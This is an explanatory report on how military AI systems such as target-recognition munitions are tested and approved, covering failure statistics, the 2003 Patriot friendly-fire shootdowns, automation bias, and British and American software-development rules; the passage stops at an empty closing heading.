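# Testing, coding practice and weapons review for military AI

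## How a military AI system is tested and approved

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that find their own targets, in software that proposes targets to staff officers, and in command-post planning tools. A state normally puts such a system through a series of tests and approvals before fielding it. Testing and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system is separate, and is usually made by officials outside the test organisation, who weigh the test results against military need, cost and schedule.

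Engineers developed most of this procedure before AI, for aircraft, missiles and radars, whose behaviour follows from physics and written rules. Many newer systems depend on machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to many examples and nobody writes the rules. The procedure still applies to these systems, but some of its steps provide weaker evidence about them than about older ones.

An invented loitering munition can illustrate the steps of testing and approval. The munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. A neural network, a type of machine-learning model, picks out armoured vehicles in the drone's camera footage. Real weapons already come close to this. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia deployed a munition called the V2U in February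 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The invented munition is American because the United States publishes more of its test rules than most countries do.

| Step | Who does it | Document that results |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The military service that wants the weapon | Requirements document, concept of employment |
| Data collection | The maker and the government programme office | Data card |
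| Training | The maker | Model card |
| Maker's tests | The maker | Contractor test reports |
| Developmental testing | Government testers working with the programme office | Developmental test report |
| Operational testing | An operational test agency, with ordinary troops | Operational test report |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Written legal opinion |
| Senior approval, for certain autonomous weapons | Top defence officials | Signed approval |
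| Fielding | The official in charge of the acquisition decision | Fielding decision |
| Software updates | Programme office, maker and testers | New model card, new test reports |

In practice, the steps do not follow as strict an order as a table suggests. Lawyers and senior officials review some weapons before development starts, and testers should begin work well before there is a working system.

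### From requirement to fielding

The army must first write down what the munition should do. Until 2025, a joint committee of senior officers validated each service's requirements. The Department of Defense's August 2025 memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, directed the committee to stop validating them as far as the law allowed and left the services responsible for their own requirements. A new process replaced the joint system in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

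A requirement for a military AI system should be measurable, so "recognise enemy vehicles" would be a poor one. A usable requirement might ask a munition to find nine in ten of a listed set of armoured vehicles at two kilometres in daylight, and to mistake no more than one in a thousand civilian vehicles for one of them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Even when a requirement is measurable, it may be based on the wrong measure. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, Josh Wallin points out that technical scores may not track performance in the field, and recommends that programme offices keep revising the measures with testers and operators.

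The requirement also determines how the weapon is classified. US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The munition is therefore semi-autonomous if a soldier picks out each vehicle on a screen before it dives, and autonomous if the soldier only marks out an area and the munition chooses among the vehicles there. The hardware may be identical in both cases. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which could plausibly count as autonomous based on their technical abilities, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. If the army instead ran the same neural network on a laptop at headquarters to list probable vehicles for an officer to consider, that would be decision-support software, which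 proposes targets, plans or assessments to people who then decide.

The maker next gathers thousands of images of vehicles and labels each with what it shows. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the rule book for operational tests of AI, the images fall into four sets. The developers train the model on one set and use a second, the validation set, to tune its settings. They share a third with the government's testers so that both sides score the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set from the developers. It shares no images with the other sets and includes examples unlike anything in the training data. Developers who have seen the test images can unintentionally tune a model towards them, so the fourth set gives the best evidence of how the model handles new images.

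A data card records where the training images came from and what the developers did to them. Testers need it because gaps in the images can cause faults in the weapon. Engineers call it "giraffing" when a model detects giraffes in pictures that have none, because giraffes were too common in its training data. Similarly, a munition could detect tanks that aren't there if nearly all its training images contained one.

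In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score that the developers have chosen. The choice of score matters because a network can do well on one measure and worse on another. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test pictures show armoured vehicles, and the network flags 60 pictures, 45 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 98%, because it classified 980 of the 1,000 pictures correctly. Its recall is 90%, because it found 45 of the 50 armoured vehicles. Its precision is only 75%, because 45 of its 60 alarms were correct, and a munition that dived on every alarm would hit something else one time in four. A network that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate. The developers report such figures on a model card, along with the model's intended uses and known weaknesses.

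The maker then tests the parts and the assembled drone. Much of this work is verification, which means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need (a different sense of the word from the "validation set" above). The drone could pass verification and fail validation if the specification described tanks in open fields but the troops encountered tanks hidden under netting in villages.

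Government testers take over in developmental testing. *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, describes the purpose of this stage as producing information on a system's capabilities and limitations while there is still time to act on it. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since 2025.) The testers look for the limits of what the munition can do. How much they can learn depends partly on the contract, because the government does not always have the right to run its own images through the network and may have to judge the network from the behaviour of the whole drone. CNAS recommends contract terms that require makers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers are not surprised by "hidden AI".

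An agency independent of the programme runs operational testing, in which ordinary soldiers use the munition under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Other testers attack the system, for instance by corrupting its data or disguising vehicles to deceive the network. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The invented munition was trained on labelled pictures of tanks, so it is close to the easiest kind of military AI to test.

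Before anyone decides to field the munition, lawyers must also have concluded that the army can use it lawfully. If the munition chooses its own targets, senior officials review it once before formal development and again before fielding. In March 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of the year, after GAO had recommended that testers contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy.

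Testing continues after the system is fielded. Enemy crews will change their camouflage, new vehicles will appear, and the maker will retrain the network to keep up. The programme manager has to specify which changes require new tests. After an update, testers do regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests with known results to check whether the new version has lost any of the old one's abilities. They also have to support ways of returning to an earlier version if the new one does not work properly.

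### Why a learned model is harder to test

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service for more than thirty years, homes in on enemy radar signals. An engineer can state its targeting rule in a sentence and work out which signals should trigger an attack. Even if the rule is bad or the code contains mistakes, a tester can check the weapon's behavior against the rule.

Nobody can write an equivalent specification for recognizing a tank in a photograph. The requirement lists vehicle types, and the images show examples of them, but no document gives the right answer for every combination of light, mud, foliage and angle. Inspecting the model does not fill these gaps. A vision network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that these generally have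 no straightforward meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. It is therefore hard to tell from the parameters whether the network has learned to recognize the outline of a turret or the tracks that tanks leave in wet ground.

It is also hard to predict where a neural network will fail. An aircraft behaves smoothly within a range of heights, speeds and weather called its performance envelope, and engineers know from physics that problems cluster near the speed of sound. They can test at selected points and calculate what happens in between. This works only if behaviour between two tested points resembles behaviour at those points. A very small change in an image can sharply change a neural network's answer, and the Department of Defense notes that in most cases no theory predicts where such jumps will occur. They may be scattered through the middle of the range of normal use. Standard test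 plans therefore tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

Testers can measure a system's worst-case performance separately from its average. They can run a search that uses each trial's result to choose the next, adjusting details such as the angle of the sun or the pattern of camouflage netting towards conditions that seem to cause errors. For some models, mathematicians can also calculate a limit on how wrong the output can be. A search can still miss a fault, and automated search tools need a simulated test environment that officials have already accepted as realistic.

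Strictly, a weapon's earlier test results no longer apply once its model has been retrained. An engineer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often show which functions depend on that line. Retraining, however, can alter parameters throughout the network, so a version that has learned to identify a new type of tank may have become worse at identifying an old one. Training also often involves chance, so two runs on identical pictures can produce different models.

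### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the munition makes 100 test dives and never picks the wrong vehicle. Its true failure rate could be zero, or it could be a few per cent and the testers were lucky. Statistics puts a limit on the luck. If the chance of failure on each dive is *p*, and the dives are independent of one another, the chance of *n* dives without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

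(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A hundred dives without a failure, then, cannot rule out that a weapon picks the wrong vehicle in 2% of attacks. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% would complete all hundred dives without a failure more than a third of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, or more than eight years of flying at ten flights a day. A single failure raises the number needed to roughly 47,000. If a retrained network counts as a new weapon, the trials must start over after each update.

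It is easy to run trials that are not independent. Thirty passes over the same parked tank on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to thirty, because if the network gets that tank right once in that light, it will probably get it right again.

A bigger limitation is that the bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose they care about four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night, which makes 24 combinations. If they spread 288 clean dives evenly, each combination gets 12, and the bound for each one alone is about 22%. If they make all 288 dives over dry grassland by day, the bound for those conditions is close to 1%, but the trials provide no bound for snow at night.

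### Carrying the result beyond the test range

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which a maker trains a model on data from many climates but tests it only in temperate Europe, and keeps adjusting it until the European results look good. The adjustments can make the model worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them, and nobody finds out because it wasn't tested there. Conditions can also shift over time, as when an enemy learns what a munition looks for and starts to hide it.

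Since no army can fly 30,000 dives in every climate, most of the test data must come from simulation. A computer can run the munition's software against thousands of invented scenes overnight, including scenes too dangerous or too rare to stage. The arithmetic is the same, but the bound now applies to failures in the simulator. Whether it also applies over a real battlefield depends on how faithful the simulator is, and a neural network may react to image details that the programmers left out because no human would notice them. Testers check the simulator by comparing simulated runs with live ones. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that its methods for doing this cannot validate the simulator where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may change abruptly, which is where the army most wants to use simulation.

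An assurance case is a written argument that links test evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. For the munition, the claim might be that it attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than one dive in a hundred over open farmland in daylight. The evidence might be 300 real dives without a wrong attack and many more in simulation. The argument would have to show that the farmland where the brigade will fight resembles the test range in the ways that affect the network, and that the brigade's munitions have the same camera and software version as those tested.

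The argument is the weakest of the three parts, because people usually do not know which factors affect the network's performance. Richard and colleagues find it weaker still for AI agents, which choose their own tools and sources over many steps. An army can make the argument easier by claiming less. For example, it can approve the munition for farmland by day and forbid its use in snow until somebody has tested it there. The restriction works only if the commander who receives the munition knows about it and follows it.

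Armed forces rely on four safeguards to keep faulty systems out of the field. Disciplined coding practice aims to prevent faults or expose them during development. Testing is meant to find those that remain. In review, lawyers and officials who did not build the weapon decide whether the evidence is good enough for its intended use. The fourth safeguard is openness about tests and new capabilities, which lets legislators, outside experts and other states examine the results of the first three.

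## The Patriot friendly-fire shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, had been in service for nineteen years when it killed three coalition airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, one Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. In April, two more shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Shortly before the war, the American general Howard Bromberg had called the tests of the newest Patriot missile "more than adequate" in an interview with the television reporter Riggs (*Blue On Blue*, 2004).

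Patriot's computer classified each object on the radar by criteria that engineers had written, such as speed, course and height, and did not use machine learning. It showed the operators a symbol for what the object appeared to be. In semi-automatic mode the system fired only if an operator authorised it, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for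 manual control. By 2002 the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that as the second aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, as the Harpy does. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

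The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It received no answer, which was a sign of a missile under the computer's criteria. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted code, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted alternative that all coalition aircraft used.

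The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning cut off from headquarters. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

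The board's summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew choosing to launch. This fits what Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita state, that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

Early reports suggested that the Tornado's crew, who were killed, had been at fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the aircraft had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft, and other reports said the crew had left the IFF off. The board found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures and had not switched off the IFF. The planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

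### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot screens near Karbala showed a ballistic missile. Riggs, who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war but relied on unnamed Army sources for this night, reports that the display showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery itself, and several batteries tracking the object. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers made ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon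 as a launcher was available. The operators could have called up data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but they had only seconds to do so and the missiles launched before they did.

Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a track where nothing was flying. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it approached and detected White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile. None of these accounts gives an IFF result, and a false track could not have answered a query. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data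 recorders was working.

### What testing had found

Testing could have exposed several of these causes, and in part it already had. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing one's own side) in tests in the early 1990s. Crews firing simulated missiles made similar errors in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one case would have shot down four F-16s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that hitting targets got more attention and money than preventing friendly fire.

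The IFF failures were just as well known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had shown the same thing. Its task force was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix. False missile tracks had also appeared at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the invasion. According to an internal Army report described by Riggs, nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

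The classification rules are a clearer example of a flaw that testing could have caught. Engineers had made the criteria for anti-radiation missiles broad enough to cover models from around the world, and the British board thought the criteria should have been limited to the known Iraqi threat. Testers could have checked for the problem by flying friendly aircraft on an ordinary approach to an air base with their transponders off.

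Reproducing the amount of friendly traffic is much harder. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would need roughly 60,000 friendly flights without an error to show that the rate was any lower, and only simulation could supply that many. Live shots at a few target missiles provide very little evidence about friendly fire, even if they all succeed.

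### Training and automation bias

One general described the Patriot operators' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, and the British board found that it had neglected false alarms. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced training time and the experience of its crews after 1991. The Army's own board of inquiry later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". A trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's maker, was with Riggs's battalion but could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

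These are good conditions for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on an incorrect output, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. Automation bias can get worse as the machine improves. Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

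Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested the effect on a task similar to the Patriot crew's. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the cadets then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing tests, and randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

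In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to them, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the claim of testing had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment, so such a claim can also make soldiers more willing to accept a wrong answer. The comparison with the public is weaker because the public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Neither survey put anyone under the stress of an incoming missile.

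Teaching crews to be sceptical also carries risk. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has similar automatic functions, but Navy training gives people a larger part in identifying aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were already fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military aircraft.

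### Operators or design

Investigators treated the two shootings differently. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 shooting, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, finding that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch.

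The best argument for blaming the operators comes from another battery, about 100 miles to the south. Minutes after White's death, its screens began to show his flight leader's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the officers there had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and did not fire. So a crew could catch the error, though this one was further to the rear and had more time.

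Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and thought the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, blamed the Army for not correcting known faults. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) examined why each protection had failed rather than who was to blame. He found that the battery that shot down the Tornado depended on Mode 4 as its only means of identification.

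A serious argument for the design was that a large missile attack could overwhelm crews who had to approve every shot, and Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against such attacks. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but thought such a system was poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

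On the published evidence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little chance of discovering the error in the minute they had. The tactical director did make a mistake ten days later, but it was deadly because a safeguard introduced less than two weeks earlier meant that an order to prepare caused the system to fire.

### The fixes and their effect

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire without approval, even in self-defence. The units faced no more ballistic missiles during the campaign and did not fire again, so nobody learned whether approval could have come in time. The restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

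British commanders called for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was making these changes. The Defense Science Board recommended repairs to Mode 4, protected return routes for aircraft, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

The Army added checks before a launch and began training crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong. But he found that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. In operational tests of later Patriot software, crews continued to make errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

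### What carries over to machine learning

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists White's death as *Incident 445*, but Patriot was technically very different from a learned system. The British board could trace the Tornado's classification to written criteria and say how those criteria should change. If a neural network had made the same error, the board would have had no such criteria to read.

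The mismatch between worldwide missile criteria and the traffic over Kuwait resembles distribution shift. The human part of the problem applies even more directly to neural networks, because an operator sees a symbol on a screen whether written rules or a neural network produced it. Suppose that software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and that a rested crew on a test range catches nine in ten of these errors. Together, the crew and the software fail for one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If a tired crew with one minute to decide catches only one error in ten, the combined failure rate is nine times as high, although the software has not changed.

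Testers therefore have to measure the operators and the software together, using crews as experienced as those who will deploy and giving them as little time to decide as they would have in combat. Hawley judged that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The same kind of test suits staff officers who approve targets that an AI proposes. Testers would have to present proposals at the pace of real operations, include some wrong ones, and count how many of those the officers reject.

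## British and American rules for writing military AI software

In 2003, a Patriot system in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado using criteria set by Patriot's engineers, which the crew could not have changed in the minute it had. Armed forces now have rules for the development stage, covering what developers and contractors should record, check and hand over before an AI system goes to a test range.

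Britain's main rule book is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to nearly all AI that the ministry develops or buys, including target recognition, planning software and chatbots for personnel departments, but not to everyday tools such as search engines. The directive uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what it recommends.

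### Who answers for a British project

Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that all its AI projects have suitable checks. All of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board also sends one of the ministry's most senior civil servants a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence.

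A project team must assess ethical risks at the start and again whenever the project changes enough to alter them. The rating combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and it determines who can approve the project. The same senior civil servant or, exceptionally, a minister decides whether to approve a project rated critical, while the organisation itself can approve one rated moderate or minor. The rating counts only residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that trusts an untested safeguard could therefore rate its project's risk too low, and a more junior official would then approve it.

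In the directive, the ministry promised a second part with guidance on these assessments. *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory, lists Part 2 as a risk assessment toolkit that is not publicly available. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a separate handbook for developers. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes the handbook's templates for model cards and for system cards, which record the risks of the whole system around a model. The handbook's legal and ethical content was unfinished when he wrote.

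Engineers normally break each software requirement into smaller ones until every piece matches some code that they can test. JSP 936 acknowledges that this is often impossible with machine learning, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise a tank". The project must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together achieve what the original requirement intended. It must also add any safety risks peculiar to AI to the system's safety case, a type of assurance case. If the gaps in the evidence create too much risk, the Ministry of Defence must not adopt AI for that purpose.

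### What each practice prevents

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, is the American counterpart to JSP 936. It is newer and covers all software, whether or not it contains AI, but it calls for many of the same practices. The invented loitering munition from the first section can illustrate the particular kind of failure each practice guards against.

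Data provenance is a record of where each training image came from and what happened to it afterwards. It helps developers deal with data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the training data. Suppose an enemy agent at a labelling company labels every white-striped tank as a lorry. The network learns to classify striped tanks as lorries, and the enemy paints white stripes on its tanks. With a provenance record, developers can trace the bad labels to their source and remove all the data that came from it.

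Separate data sets prevent falsely high scores. JSP 936 requires three, with one reserved for a separate team that verifies the result. Splitting a single collection at random may not be enough, because neighbouring frames of the same video can end up in different sets. A network that has memorised the hedge behind a tank will then appear to recognise the tank. The directive therefore recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible.

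Version control means keeping every version of the code, the data and the weights (the network's parameters), with a record of where each version was installed. Without it, a maker may not know which network a crashed munition was running. Keeping the code alone is not enough, because retraining may not reproduce the same network.

Automated regression tests detect when a system loses an ability in an update. In adversarial testing, testers look for camouflage or markings that fool the network, so that the maker can correct the errors before an enemy exploits them. The US instruction also requires test attacks on the systems that build and deliver the software, because an intruder there could replace the munition's network instead of having to fool it.

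Documented limits prevent people from using a system where nobody has shown that it works. Engineers call the permitted conditions, such as open farmland in daylight, the operational design domain. Under JSP 936, the project must define this domain, demonstrate safe behaviour outside it, and keep checking whether the real conditions still fall within it.

The last three practices matter most once the system is in use. Logging helps investigators reconstruct a failure. They could not fully reconstruct the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown because the battalion's data recorders were not working. A staged release sends an update to a few units first, so a fault does not reach the whole force at once. A fault that appears in one flight in a hundred has a 63% chance of showing up in the first unit's first hundred flights. Rollback lets troops return to an earlier version, so they can keep using the weapon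 if an update is faulty.

| Practice | JSP 936 | US instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Compulsory from collection to use | Compulsory record of major datasets used to generate or test software |
| Separate data sets | Compulsory | No specific rule |
| Version control | Compulsory for data that affect the output | Compulsory record of components and build history |
| Regression tests | Compulsory after an update | Automated tests with every code change, as far as practical |
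| Adversarial testing | Compulsory analysis of possible attacks | Compulsory, continuous or periodic |
| Documented limits | Compulsory | Known weaknesses recorded for shared software |
| Logging | Compulsory monitoring, no specific rule on logs | Compulsory |
| Staged release | Controlled release is a planning aim | No specific rule, frequent releases encouraged |
| Rollback | No specific rule, but unsafe systems must leave service | Compulsory |

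JSP 936 is stricter than the US instruction about the data that shape a model, but less strict about running and repairing software. The difference arises partly because the Department of Defense covers separate data sets in a different document, its operational test manual for AI.

### A better average and a worse weapon

Suppose the munition's maker learns that enemy crews have started to hide tanks under netting. It adds pictures of netted tanks to the training data, retrains the network and runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 test images. The figures here are invented.

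| Vehicle class | Images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 600 | 540 (90%) | 576 (96%) |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 300 | 270 (90%) | 282 (94%) |
| Farm tractors | 100 | 95 (95%) | 80 (80%) |
| All vehicles | 1,000 | 905 (90.5%) | 938 (93.8%) |

The overall score has risen by more than three percentage points, but the network now misclassifies four times as many tractors. It may be confusing tractors under tarpaulins with tanks under nets. If the munition attacks whatever the network classifies as armoured, the update has made it much more dangerous to farmers, even though it now finds tanks more reliably.

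Even the rise in average accuracy depends on the mix of test images. On a road where half the vehicles are tractors, a quarter are tanks and a quarter are personnel carriers, the old version would be right 92.5% of the time and the new one 87.5%.

Testers also have to check that the drop is not due to chance. Suppose the new version corrected two of the old version's five tractor errors and made 17 new ones, so 19 answers changed between right and wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would then happen less than once in a thousand tries, so the drop is almost certainly real.

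With only ten tractors in the test set, testers could easily have missed the problem. A network that classifies 80% of tractors correctly will get all ten right about one time in nine. JSP 936 notes that rare classes might need to be more common in the data than in the real world. It also requires testing of both old and new behaviour after an update, and says to rule out "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an ability as it learns a new one.

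An automated regression test would compare each class's score with its previous score after every retraining and block the release if any fell by more than, say, two points. The maker could then add pictures of covered tractors and train again. But repeated retraining would gradually tune the network to those 100 tractors, so the final check needs new pictures from the separate verification team.

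### The American guidelines and toolkit

Before the 2026 instruction, the Pentagon mainly tried to guide AI developers with questions. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published guidelines in November 2021. According to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, vendors, military partners and programme managers must answer questions on worksheets during planning, development and deployment. The questions include who might use the technology, whom it might harm and how to avoid that harm, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI*.

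The unit wrote the guidelines for its own programmes only. Co-author Bryce Goodman said they were no cure-all and could not offer a reliable way to fix biased data, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). A worksheet can prompt developers of target-recognition software to consider errors involving tractors, but it does not set a limit on how many such errors are acceptable.

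In November 2023 the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, announced a Responsible AI Toolkit. It guides project teams through assessments they can adapt to their own systems, and records the results. The toolkit's current status is unclear. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy omitted ethical use. But in October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still described Responsible AI as the department's approach and the CDAO as the office in charge of it.

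The office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026, GAO found, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities for the gap, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during it that the council could have helped with.

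GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for four projects said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). These answers show that a Pentagon AI project can proceed without requirements based on the tenets, but ten selected cases cannot establish how common such gaps are among the 378 AI uses the Pentagon counted in February 2026.

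### When AI writes the code

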